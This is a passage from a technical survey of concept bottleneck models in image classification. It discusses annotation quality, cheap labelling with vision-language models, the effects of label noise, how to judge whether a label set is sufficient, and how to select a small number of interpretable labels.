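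*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports that CUB's 112 labels are "present" 20% of the time. If that figure describes the class-level labels, an annotator who answered "absent" to everything would match them 80% of the time, and an agreement of 82% would be only two percentage points better.

In 64% to 65% of the disagreements, the annotator marked a property as present that the class-level label marked as absent. This is surprising, because the more obvious worry is the reverse, such as a "white belly" label on a picture that doesn't show the belly. The vote causes some of these disagreements. If a species has a red-breasted male and a brown female, and most of the photographs show females, the class-level label marks the red breast as absent even for the males. Annotator mistakes cause others. Saralajew and colleagues show an example in which the annotator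 marked body and tail properties although only the bird's head was visible.

The remaining disagreements, where the class-level label is "present" and the annotator did not see the property, are fewer but affect a larger share of the "present" labels. With 20% of labels present, a rough calculation suggests that the image-level annotation contradicts about a third of the class-level "present" labels, which are the ones a person would look for in the picture, and about 15% of the "absent" ones.

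Annotators agreed less on properties that are hard to see, such as details of shape and the tail, than on overall colour and size. The higher agreement on size is odd, since size is hard to judge from a photograph. Annotators may have recognised the general kind of bird and inferred its size, in which case they again agreed without seeing the property.

Class-level labels also weaken the usual test of a label detector. A model that recognises the species can output that species' labels and score 100% without detecting any of them in the image. Its prediction of a white belly counts as correct even when the bird's belly is out of the frame. If the image-level annotations are right, a detector that accurately reported what each image shows would match the class-level labels only about 82% of the time, so a score well above that has to come from recognising the species.

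Real models do score well above that. Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint bottleneck model on each kind of label and tested it against both:

| Trained on | Match with class-level labels | Match with image-level labels | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level labels | about 95% | 81% | 72.6% |
| Image-level labels | 84% | 80% | 58.2% |

The model trained on class-level labels does much better in two of the three columns, but it is hardly any better at matching what annotators saw in the individual image. Its accuracy in naming species is 14 points higher, though a good part of that lead may come from cues that the labels don't describe. A classifier that received only the true image-level labels named 37.5% of the birds correctly. A more restricted model trained on class-level labels often used the bird's head to predict labels for its wings and tail.

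This makes class-level labels a poor choice when people are supposed to check the labels against the picture. They are much safer when every member of the class has the property and the picture shows it. Every German "no entry" sign is round, so a class-level "round" label is wrong only if the photograph cuts off the sign or something covers it.

Dataset builders can repair some of the damage without labelling everything. They can give a species separate rows for males, females and young birds, and record which kind each photograph shows. They can also record which parts are visible, so that "white belly" becomes "cannot tell" wherever the belly is hidden. For CUB's 15 body parts, that would take 11,788 × 15 = 176,820 judgments, about an eighth of the full job, but CUB's part positions already include which parts are visible.

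### Letting a vision-language model annotate

Software can label every image for much less money. De Santis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 annotate images in grids of 25. Annotating up to 1,000 images this way cost $0.14 per label. At that price, all 1.3 million CUB judgments would cost about $185.

De Santis and colleagues tested GPT-4.1's annotations on 293 of CUB's original attributes, with 25 random images for each. Given only the attribute's name and a grid of those images, GPT-4.1 matched the human annotations 65.9% of the time. Adding a grid of 25 positive examples raised the match to 69.5%. Showing the test images one at a time raised it to 74.0%, but took 25 times as many requests. They estimate that this increase in requests would raise the bill for ImageNet's thousand classes from $370 to $9,250.

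These percentages show that examples and single images help, but they don't measure how good GPT-4.1 is. Some of the mismatches are human annotators' errors. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so κ could be very low even with a raw match of 70%. Newer models may also do better. The safest approach is to treat the model as one more annotator in the pilot and compute its κ with each person and its "cannot tell" rate for every label.

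Labeling with CLIP costs even less, but the labels are often much worse. Debole and colleagues tested three existing methods that get their labels from vision-language models without human annotation, and measured label quality with the macro F1 score. F1 combines the share of "present" answers that are right with the share of present properties that the model finds. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "absent". A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always answers "absent" can't score above 0.5.

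The three methods scored between 0.54 and 0.57 on the labels for Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-generated pictures of simple objects in plain colours, which ought to be easy. On photographs of skin lesions, all three scored 0.42, which is worse than answering "absent" every time.

As with random words, a method with bad labels could still give good final answers. On Shapes3D, one method scored 0.57 on the labels and 0.96 on the final class.

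### Leaving some labels blank

Another way to save money is to annotate only some of the image–label pairs and leave the rest out of the label loss, as De Santis and colleagues do. If an image has losses of 0.2 and 0.4 on two annotated labels and no annotation for a third, its average label loss is 0.3, whatever the detector outputs for the third. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) similarly drops missing labels from the probability maximised in training, using a model that also learns which labels tend to occur together.

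The choice of images to annotate affects what a label's detector learns. For each label, De Santis and colleagues choose up to 500 images that probably show the property, based on the activity of a unit in the trained network, and an equal number that probably don't. Half of the second group look similar to images in the first, so the detector has to learn the property itself rather than the general scene. They also spread both groups across the final classes so that no label just indicates a single class.

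Semi-supervised training goes a step further and fills in the blanks. Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, assume that every training image has its final class but only a few have intermediate labels. For an image without labels, their method works as follows:

1. It finds the annotated images whose features, as computed by an image encoder, are most similar.
2. It averages their labels, giving closer images more weight. If one neighbour at distance 0.1 has a black cap and another at distance 0.3 doesn't, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the estimate for "black cap" is 0.75.
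3. It makes a second estimate from the image itself, by measuring how well each region matches the model's internal representation of the label and averaging over the regions.
4. During training, it penalises differences between the two estimates, in addition to the usual class loss and the label loss on annotated images.

Hu and colleagues report that, averaged over four datasets, a semi-supervised model trained with 10% of the images annotated had label accuracy 2.4 percentage points below that of the best model trained on full annotation, and class accuracy 3.9 points below. The gap was much larger on CUB, where species accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 79.8% for the best model trained on full annotation. On a set of animal photographs, the semi-supervised model was slightly ahead.

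The bird results probably also overstate how well the method fills in missing labels. The fully annotated models predicted up to 96% of the labels correctly, which suggests that the researchers used class-level labels, identical for every image of a species. If so, one annotated image per species would be enough to fill in the missing labels without error, because the species of every training image is known and the labels could simply be copied. That would also explain why species accuracy was barely higher with three annotated images per species (67.7%) than with one (66.7%). A fair test of how well the method fills in missing labels needs image-level labels, which can differ within a species.

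### Spreading a few expert labels

Debole and colleagues combine a vision-language model with a small amount of expert annotation. They observe that CLIP is unreliable at predicting whether an image shows a particular property, but tends to place similar images close together. Their method, VH-CBM, uses only this placement, not CLIP's predictions, to extend an expert's labels to nearby images.

The tool for this is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value at a new point from the known values around it, and also reports how uncertain the prediction is. It needs a rule for how strongly two images should influence each other. VH-CBM uses

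K(a, b) = α² exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ρ²),

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the two images in CLIP's representation, and α and ρ are numbers that the program fits to the data. The influence is strongest at distance zero and fades as the images get further apart. How quickly it fades depends on ρ.

As a simplified example, suppose that α and ρ are both 1, that an expert has annotated a single image, scoring it +1 for "black cap", and that without any annotations the model predicts a score of 0 with a variance of 1. For an image at distance 0.5 from the annotated one, K is 0.88, so the predicted score is 0.88 and the variance falls to 1 − 0.88² ≈ 0.22, which makes the prediction fairly certain. For an image at distance 2, K is only 0.14, so the predicted score is 0.14 and the variance stays at about 0.98, almost as high as it was without the annotation.

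The full procedure has these steps:

1. Run all training images through the vision-language model's image encoder, and store the list of numbers it produces for each.
2. Have an expert annotate every label on a small random set. The experiments started with 40 images.
3. Fit a Gaussian process for each label on those images. If a label has several exclusive values, such as the colours of an object, the values share one probability, so that a high score for red lowers the score for blue.
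4. Predict label scores for the whole training set, and train a linear class predictor on them. This step needs the final class of every image but no further labels.
5. If the budget allows, have the expert annotate more and repeat from step 3.

A new image goes through the same encoder, Gaussian processes and class predictor. The result is still a bottleneck model.

Debole and colleagues added annotations in five rounds, each equivalent to 60 fully annotated images, bringing the total to the equivalent of 340 images. That is about 1% of the training data for the two larger datasets and 5% to 7% for the smaller ones. The table gives the labels' macro F1 scores for the version that uses CLIP.

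| Dataset | Share annotated | Best method without human labels | Ordinary bottleneck, same number of annotated images | VH-CBM | Ordinary bottleneck, everything annotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 0.71% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CelebA (faces) | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Derma (skin lesions) | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| CUB (birds) | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

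Annotating around 1% of the images closed most of the gap between CLIP's labels and full annotation on objects, and more than half of it on faces. On birds, VH-CBM's labels were about 32% better than CLIP's with less than 1% of the annotations, but the high scores suggest that the test used class-level labels, in which case some of the improvement comes from recognising species. In the skin dataset, the labels are seven types of lesion, and the final class is malignant or benign. These labels are diagnoses, so we can learn little from the result about properties that an ordinary person can see.

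VH-CBM's label scores were also well calibrated, meaning that a label with a score of 70% was present about 70% of the time. Its calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.04, while ordinary bottleneck models had errors above 0.3 even with full annotation. Good calibration helps a person decide which labels to check.

The Gaussian process may not always be worth using. When DINO replaced CLIP as the encoder, a simple linear model trained on the same representations, with the same number of annotated images, did about as well on faces and skin lesions. The linear model is also much faster to fit, so it is sensible to try it first.

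#### Choosing what to annotate next

A Gaussian process estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, which can help choose the labels an expert should look at. Debole and colleagues compared this active selection with random selection. For faces, which have 39 labels each, they drew 60 images per round in the random version and had all 60 × 39 = 2,340 labels annotated. In the active version, they randomly drew 95 images, which gave 3,705 image–label pairs, and had the 2,340 most uncertain annotated. Drawing a random pool first stops the program from using the annotations on a cluster of near-identical images.

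Active and random choice lead to similar final scores. With CLIP, active choice raised the labels' F1 score by 0.01 to 0.03 on all four datasets. With DINO, random choice scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher on three datasets and the same on the fourth. The researchers present active choice as an advantage of their method, but these results give little reason to use it.

Choosing images at random also has practical benefits. An expert can quickly answer several questions about an image once it is open, whereas the active version may request half the labels on one image and only a handful on the next. Randomly chosen images can also be used to estimate how common each label is, while the most uncertain cases would give a biased estimate.

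### How much wrong labels matter

All these shortcuts put some wrong labels into the training data. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect by flipping each training label with a fixed probability, from "present" to "absent" or the other way round. These are the results for CUB:

| Labels flipped | Label accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every label |
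|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Flipping 10% of the intermediate labels lowered species accuracy by almost 17 percentage points. Flipping the species names as well lowered it only slightly more, so the errors in the intermediate labels caused nearly all of the loss. The model was more robust on AwA2, a set of animal photographs, where accuracy fell from 86% to 82% with 20% of labels flipped, but to 42% with 40% flipped.

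Label accuracy is a very poor warning sign here, since it fell by only 11 points while species accuracy collapsed. Hu and colleagues got a similar result with a different method. They filled in missing labels by copying them from similar images, then trained an ordinary bottleneck model on them. The model predicted 85% of the labels correctly but identified the species of just 9.8% of the birds. Because 80% of the labels mark a feature as absent, a detector can reach 85% accuracy while missing most of the features that are present.

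Annotation errors affect rare labels most. Suppose 5% of 10,000 images show a property. Flipping 10% of the labels leaves 450 of the 500 true examples marked "present", but also marks 950 of the 9,500 other images "present". More than two thirds of the "present" labels are then wrong. If half the images showed the property, the same error rate would make only a tenth of the "present" labels wrong.

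Park and colleagues found that about 23% of the labels lost more accuracy than average in the experiment. With 40% of labels flipped, the model predicted only 40% of these vulnerable labels correctly, compared with almost 99% of the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five labels that most influenced the species' score were all vulnerable. The researchers suspect that these labels are more ambiguous, but they also point out that flipping gives rare properties more false examples than true ones. A property that few species share is both rare and useful for telling species apart, which helps explain why the vulnerable labels are also influential. If there is only enough money to check some of the annotations, it makes sense to start with the "present" answers for rare labels.

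Correcting the labels afterwards does not fully undo the harm, as the last column of the table shows. The class predictor was also trained on bad data, so it makes mistakes even when given correct labels. The model trained with 40% of labels flipped still did worse with all 112 labels corrected than the cleanly trained model did with no corrections. The models trained on flipped labels were also more sensitive to mistakes by the person making the corrections.

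Changes to training help a little. Park and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for network weights that still work well after small changes. With 20% of labels flipped, it raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%. The gain was slightly larger with no labels flipped, so the benefit is not specific to bad labels. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a different label loss, adapted from methods that train a model to prefer one answer to another. Models trained with this loss generally kept more of their ability to detect the labels, and even with 40% flipped they sometimes beat more complex models trained with the standard loss.

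Randomly flipping labels is a convenient test, but the flips differ from the errors annotators make. With enough images, a detector can average out random errors but not consistent ones, such as workers always calling a rufous belly red, or a vote marking the red breast as absent in every picture of a species whose males have one. The detector will learn the wrong meaning and then score well on a test set with the same mistake. Extra annotators don't help if they all share the misunderstanding, so the definition has to be right before full annotation begins.

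## Deciding which labels are enough, and how many to keep

Labels can be visible, quick to annotate and correctly annotated, and still not identify the class. The labels round, triangular and red can't identify a yellow square, however accurately a detector predicts them. Adding labels helps, but each one takes time to annotate and gives people more to read, so whoever chooses the labels needs to know when to stop adding them.

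### The best accuracy the labels allow

A set of labels is sufficient if the image adds no information about the class once the labels are known. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes this condition as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, where I(Y; X | C) is the mutual information between the class Y and the image X given the labels C.

That quantity is hard to compute for photographs. It is easier to work with the best accuracy that any predictor can reach from the labels alone:

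A* = Σ_c max_y P(y, c)

Here P(y, c) is the share of all images that belong to class y and have the combination of labels c. For each combination, the best possible predictor chooses the most common class. Adding up P(y, c) for these choices gives the proportion of images it classifies correctly.

Take four traffic signs that are equally common:

| Sign | Round | Triangular | Red | White horizontal bar |
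|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prohibited for all vehicles | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Danger warning | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue instruction, such as "turn right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only the first three labels, the two prohibition signs have the same combination. A predictor assigns both to the same class, so it gets one wrong and A* = 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. More training cannot raise this limit. Adding "white horizontal bar" gives every sign its own combination and raises A* to 1.

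The value also depends on how common the classes are. If 40% of the signs were "no entry" and 10% were "prohibited for all vehicles", the first three labels would raise A* to 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.90, but the best predictor would still get every "prohibited for all vehicles" sign wrong. Anyone who cares about rare classes should therefore check accuracy for each class separately.

Labels can also vary between images of the same class. Suppose the signs are equally common again, but mud hides the bar in a fifth of the "no entry" photographs, and annotators mark it absent. Those photographs make up 5% of the total and now have the same labels as the other prohibition sign, so A* falls from 1 to 0.95.

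An A* below 1 isn't always the labels' fault, because some images don't settle the class either. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) deals with this by comparing the labels with an unrestricted model:

completeness = (best accuracy from labels − chance) / (accuracy of the unrestricted model − chance)

For the four signs, chance is 0.25. If an ordinary network recognises all of them, the first three labels have a completeness of (0.75 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.67. The score was designed to explain a trained network, but *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) points out that it can also measure whether the labels are enough for a dataset, with the true classes in place of the network's predictions. If the score is too low, the paper suggests annotating more labels.

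### Why real lists are longer than the minimum

Since k yes-or-no labels have 2^k possible combinations, they can separate at most 2^k classes. Eight labels could in principle separate CUB's 200 species, since 2^8 = 256, but the usual list has 112 labels.

One reason is that useful labels rarely divide the classes evenly. To separate 200 species with eight labels, each label would have to apply to roughly half of them, independently of the other seven. But a bird with a black crown often has a black nape too, and an orange bill may apply to only a few species. In the sign example, "triangular" is redundant because every sign that isn't round is triangular. Removing it leaves A* unchanged, both with and without the bar.

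Using the minimum number of labels also leaves no room for mistakes. If a detector gets each of eight labels right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all eight right in only about 66% of images (0.95^8). When nearly every combination of labels belongs to some species, a single error usually leads to the wrong one. Extra labels provide overlapping evidence, so the class predictor can still identify the species when one label is wrong or the feature it describes is hidden.

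Leaving out too many labels lowers accuracy substantially. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on CUB with only 22 labels. An independently trained bottleneck model, which could use little besides those labels, named 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model that could also pass 500 unnamed numbers to the class predictor reached 73.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that real lists are usually incomplete and that some leakage is worth accepting. Whether to accept leakage is a decision about how to train the model, not which labels to include.

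### Measuring sufficiency on real annotations

The formula for A* is unreliable when the list of labels is long. With 112 labels, almost every photograph may have its own combination, and then the "most common class" for each combination is just the class of one image. The formula would give an accuracy near 1 even if the labels were random. A more reliable estimate is the labels-only accuracy, which is measured by training a classifier on the annotated labels of some images and testing it on others.

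Saralajew and colleagues tried this on CUB's image-level labels with a linear model, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. The neural network did best, with the 37.5% already mentioned. The linear model was only slightly worse, so a more complicated class predictor would probably not have helped much. Keeping only the most certain annotations lowered accuracy considerably, because it removed useful information along with the errors.

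The 37.5% figure is a reference point, not an upper limit. CUB's annotations are noisy, and better ones could support higher accuracy. Yes-or-no labels also discard differences of degree. Two birds may both count as having a "yellow belly" although one belly is pale and the other bright, and a detector's score can reflect that difference. Finally, the classifier had only about 24 training images per species, so it may not have found the best rule. A bottleneck model that reaches 70% may therefore be using legitimate evidence, but the gap is large enough that the source of the extra accuracy should be investigated.

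This test doesn't work with class-level labels, because the classifier only has to memorise one row of labels per species. Labels-only accuracy is then 100% as long as no two species share a row, even if half the labels are invisible in the photographs.

Detector scores are also a poor substitute for annotations, since a long list of labels can seem sufficient simply because of its length. Enough meaningless labels can reproduce an ordinary linear classifier, as with the random words. A theorem in *VLG-CBM* (2024) shows that fewer random labels partly reproduce it, with the expected squared error falling linearly as labels are added. If 512 numbers describe an image, 256 random labels would remove about half the error. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in practice, with trained labels only marginally more accurate than an equal number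 of random ones.

For lists without annotations, *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that needs no training. A vision-language model scores every label against an image. The check converts these scores into shares that add up to 1 and computes their entropy, −Σ p log p, which is low when a few labels dominate. If four labels have shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.59; if all four shares are equal, it is 1.39. The researchers calculate entropy for single images and for each class's average scores.

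Low entropy suggests that the labels are relevant to the images, which helps to filter out lists of random words, but it doesn't show that the labels are sufficient. Two prohibition signs could both score high on "round" and "red" and low on everything else, so their entropy would be low even though the labels couldn't distinguish them. Longer lists also have a higher maximum entropy, so it is fairest to compare lists of the same length.

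### Labels that are harder to learn than the class

A sufficient list is useful only if a network can detect the labels. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that the labels were often harder to detect than the classes they were meant to explain. People tend to assume the opposite, since a bathtub seems simpler than a bathroom.

They took image features from ResNet18, a small network trained on ImageNet, and fitted a linear detector for each label. They scored the detectors by average precision, which is 100% if every image with the property ranks above every image without it. Because rare properties are harder to score well on, they normalised the results as if each label were as rare as one of the classes. The medians were:

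| Images | Labels | Final classes |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 2.3% | 65.9% |
| Scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |

The network scored 43.3% at recognising bathrooms. It scored lower on each of the five labels that contributed most to the explanation of "bathroom": toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). A network that recognises bathrooms better than any of these objects probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by finding the objects first. All ten scenes that the researchers picked at random had at least one top-five label that scored lower than the scene itself.

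The normalisation makes the label figures look worse than they would seem in practice. Suppose a detector finds 80% of black wings and wrongly reports them in 5% of other birds. If a fifth of the birds have black wings, 80% of its positive answers are right. If only one bird in 200 had them, 7% of its positive answers would be right. The normalised scores are reasonable for comparing labels with classes, but a user can't work out from them how often the label "black wing" is correct.

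These results also come from an old, small network with simple detectors, and newer methods do much better. De Santis and colleagues, who draw their labels from patterns in a trained network, report that even for the worst tenth of their bird labels, detectors ranked a positive image above a negative one 79% of the time. For the worst tenth of labels from a language model's list, the figure was 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The two studies use different measures, so their numbers can't be used to measure how much detectors have improved since 2022. But the gap between the two sets of bird labels shows that the choice of labels still matters. Anyone with a few hundred annotated images can fit a quick detector for each candidate label, then drop or redefine the labels that the detectors can't learn.

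Ramaswamy and colleagues also showed that the images used to select labels affect which labels are chosen. They explained one scene classifier using labels from two collections of annotated photographs. With one collection, the main labels for "corn field" were field, plant, sky and streetlight. With the other, they were tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard. Dogs appeared in 12% of the images in the second collection and 0.5% in the first. Labels should therefore be selected using images like those the classifier will be used on.

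### How many labels people can check

In the same study, Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 125 Mechanical Turk workers ten scenes each. Three groups got a list of 8, 16 or 32 labels and marked which ones were present. A program used their answers to update the on-screen scores of four possible classes, and the participants then guessed which class the model had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example images per class instead of labels.

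| | 8 labels | 16 labels | 32 labels | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present properties that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Model's class identified | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

People with longer lists missed more. They also spent less time on each label (about 2.2 seconds with 8 labels and 1.4 seconds with 32), which suggests they were hurrying. They may also have missed more because the longer lists included less conspicuous objects.

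Recognition results varied a lot, with standard deviations of 25 to 28 percentage points. If the groups had about 30 people each, the difference between 16 and 32 labels could easily be chance, but the 15-point drop from 8 to 32 is less likely to be. For identifying the model's class, the last row gives the accuracy of choosing the class that scored highest based on people's answers. More labels made no difference there, and labels were barely better than example images, which took less time.

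The researchers recommend using no more than 32 labels in an explanation, partly because of what study participants said they preferred. Explanations with more labels matched the model's predictions more often, so participants had to weigh accuracy against simplicity. Given five lengths to choose from, 28% chose 8 labels, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Nobody had to find 64 properties in an image, so the study did not establish how many labels people can handle. The participants also knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

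These human results remain relevant as vision models improve. A stronger detector can output a thousand accurate label scores, but the person checking them still has to look for each property. However, newer methods can keep a long list of labels for the whole task and use only a few for each decision.

### Using few labels per decision

The most common way to do this is to train a sparse class predictor, in which most weights are zero. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) adds a penalty to the class loss that depends mainly on the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose giving "white bar" a weight of 0.1 would lower the class loss by 0.002, and the penalty is 0.05 times the weight. The penalty would rise by 0.005, which is more than the class loss would fall, so training sets the weight to zero. The researchers adjusted the penalty until each class had 25 to 35 nonzero weights, which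 they considered few enough to interpret.

When there are few classes, limiting the number of nonzero weights leaves the model few labels to use. With three classes and an average of five weights each, it can use at most 15. But pictures of the same class can look very different, and De Santis and colleagues give the example of pineapples growing in a field and pineapples already peeled. They therefore count the labels that contribute to each image's score, as in their test with random phrases, so the model can use different labels for different pictures.

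The table shows how accurate their models were when each score used about five labels, and the average accuracy over six settings from 5 to 30 labels.

| Images | Labels on the list | About 5 labels per score | Average, 5 to 30 labels | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 278 | 73.7% | 74.2% | 76.7% |
| Skin lesions | 73 | 72.8% | 75.5% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet | 2,648 | 72.2% | 73.6% | 76.2% |

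Five labels were nearly enough on birds, but accuracy dropped more on skin lesions. With the label-free method of 2023, going down to five labels reduced accuracy much more, to 58.1% on birds compared with an average of 71.1%. The number of labels a decision needs therefore depends on how good the labels are.

Several other methods show the same diminishing returns. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares 30, 50 and 100 labels per class with the full list and finds only slight gains from using more, the largest on a difficult set of scenes. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), 50 labels in total already give reasonable accuracy, and the gains almost stop at 300. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) describes a model that selects labels separately for each image, using an average of 21 out of roughly 3,000 for ImageNet.

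*CBM-Bench* (2026) tests whether a trained model's decisions depend mainly on a few labels. It ranks the labels by how much the true class's score changes when each one is masked, then removes them in that order and records how quickly accuracy falls. It also starts with every label masked and restores them one at a time. If accuracy recovers after the first few are restored, a person can concentrate on those.

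### Choosing a subset

Ranking labels one by one can fill the list with redundant labels. In the sign example, "round" and "triangular" each raise A* from 0.25 to 0.5 when used alone. Once the list contains "round", adding "triangular" doesn't change A*, while adding "red" raises it to 0.75. A good selection method therefore has to judge each label together with those already chosen.

Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Concept Models*, do this with a class predictor that can work from any subset. It receives the label scores, with zeros for the labels it may not use, followed by a mask that says which labels are in use. If only the first and third of three labels are allowed, the input is

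(c₁, 0, c₃, 1, 0, 1).

Without the mask, the predictor couldn't distinguish an absent property from one whose label was left out. During training, the program keeps picking at random how many labels to include and then which ones, so the predictor learns to work with any subset.

For each new image, a search then picks the subset. Forward selection starts with no labels and, at each step, adds the one that makes the prediction most certain. Backward elimination starts with all of them and, at each step, removes the least useful one. Backward elimination worked better, perhaps because forward selection has to choose its first labels before the rest of the subset is known.

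On CUB, the predictor reached 76.1% with six of the 28 attribute groups, compared with 75.3% with all 28. Corrections also had more effect, because each group had more influence on the prediction. After a few corrections, models with small subsets overtook the one that used every group.

CUB still needed annotations for more than six groups, because the search chooses different groups for different images and needs the predicted scores of all 28 to do so. The mask also tells the class predictor which groups the search chose, and that choice may reveal something about the species. The labels were also class-level, so their scores probably reflected the species as a whole.

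Barker and colleagues then asked 30 people to choose the groups themselves. Each person saw 30 bird photographs and ticked the properties that seemed relevant to identifying the species. The model was less accurate with these choices than with the same number of groups picked at random. People often chose shape and bill length, which the search rarely chose, and they seldom chose the colour of the nape or under the tail. Some said they didn't understand those terms.

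The participants weren't necessarily birdwatchers, and the test measured what helped the model, which may differ from what helps a person. Still, the result is a good reason not to shorten a list by intuition. A program shouldn't make the choice alone either, because a label such as "nape colour" explains little to someone who doesn't know where the nape is.

A pruned list should also preserve what people may want to know besides the class. *ReCBM* (2026) prioritises labels that affect the class and are hard to infer from the others. It then looks for a small set from which the model can recover both the class and the dropped labels. For the four signs, this would favour dropping "triangular", because anyone who knows whether a sign is round can tell whether it is triangular.

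### Adding labels where the classifier still fails

Selection can also start from the classifier's mistakes. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) begin with an ordinary classifier, called the teacher, and a large pool of unnamed patterns that a sparse autoencoder has found in image features. They build up a small bottleneck model that imitates the teacher:

1. Fit the teacher's outputs as closely as possible using the patterns selected so far. The differences that remain are the residual, R.
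2. Find the images with the largest residuals. In each, mark the regions that matter to the teacher but not to the small model.
3. Make a shortlist of patterns that are active in those regions in several images.
4. Score each pattern on the shortlist by how well it matches the residual, and add the best one.
5. Retrain the small model and repeat. Stop when it is about as accurate as the teacher, when several rounds bring no improvement, when no useful pattern is left or when the process reaches a set number of rounds.

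For a teacher with one output, the score in step 4 is |c · R| / ‖c‖, where c lists the pattern's strength in every image. Suppose we have one image of each of the four signs, in the order of the table, and the teacher outputs 1 for "no entry" and 0 for the others. With "round" and "red" already selected, the best fit gives both prohibition signs 0.5, so the residual R is (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0). "White bar" has c = (1, 0, 0, 0) and scores 0.5. "Triangular" has c = (0, 0, 1, 0) and scores 0. A pattern such as "scratched" that appears on every sign but the second has c = (1, 0, 1, 1) and scores 0.5 / √3 ≈ 0.29. The program therefore adds "white bar", which has the highest score.

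After selection, the researchers train the final model with nested dropout. At each step, they keep a random number of labels from the start of the list and set the rest to zero, so the model learns to classify images from the first five labels, the first 20 or all of them. After training, it can take labels in order and stop once its confidence is high enough. It needed two labels to pass 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla and 14 to reach 95% on one of a polar bear.

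| Images | Classes | Labels selected | Accuracy compared with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (everyday things) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 points |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

The number of classes is a poor guide to how many labels are needed. Seven kinds of skin lesion needed far more labels than 102 kinds of flower, although the teacher for skin lesions was also weak, which made the selection less reliable. Averaged over the six datasets, the full method used 145 labels and scored 0.4 points below the teacher. Picking patterns at random used 231 labels and scored 2.1 points below the teacher, with a gap of almost 12 points on skin lesions.

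These counts are for graded scores, which carry more information than a yes or no. When Stammer and colleagues restricted the labels to present or absent, Imagenette needed 90 labels instead of 34, and flowers needed 335 instead of 166. People checking labels by eye will usually judge them as present or absent, so the larger counts are more realistic for a list that people have to correct.

The method also inherits the teacher's faults. If the teacher recognises a boat by the water around it, the selection will favour a pattern for water. An automated system names the patterns only at the end, and the names can be wrong. One pattern called "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet" also responded to what were probably the handles of chainsaws. Someone still has to check the names by hand, which is manageable for 34 patterns and much easier than for a pool of 8,192.

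The scoring step would also work for hand-written labels, because it needs only one value per image for each candidate label. Someone with a few dozen annotated images per class could use the true classes in place of the teacher's outputs, add labels in order of their scores, and measure accuracy on held-out test images. If accuracy levels off too low, it would help to look at the images with the largest residuals. These will include signs that share every label but belong to different classes, and a person comparing two such signs can name the feature that distinguishes them, such as a white bar.

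## Choosing labels by where they lie in the image

The white bar that distinguishes "no entry" from "prohibited for all vehicles" is in the middle of the sign. A person checking that label knows where to look, and a program can test whether the detector used the same spot. Other labels describe how several parts fit together or what the whole picture is like, so no single spot is enough to tell whether they apply. Sorting candidate labels by location before annotation starts is useful because location determines what annotators should mark and how much of the image the detector needs.

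### Parts, relations and whole scenes

"Red wing" is a part label, because one region of the image shows whether it applies. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) define a label's local region as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to predict the label fully. For "red wing", this region is the wing, so anyone who doubts the label can check it there.

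A relation label describes how parts are arranged. In *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) give the example of teapots and vases, which can share parts such as a handle and a spout, so a list of parts may not tell them apart. A heat map that highlights both parts doesn't show that their arrangement matters. The researchers' program locates the parts that a trained network relies on and learns logical rules about them, such as "spout right of handle".

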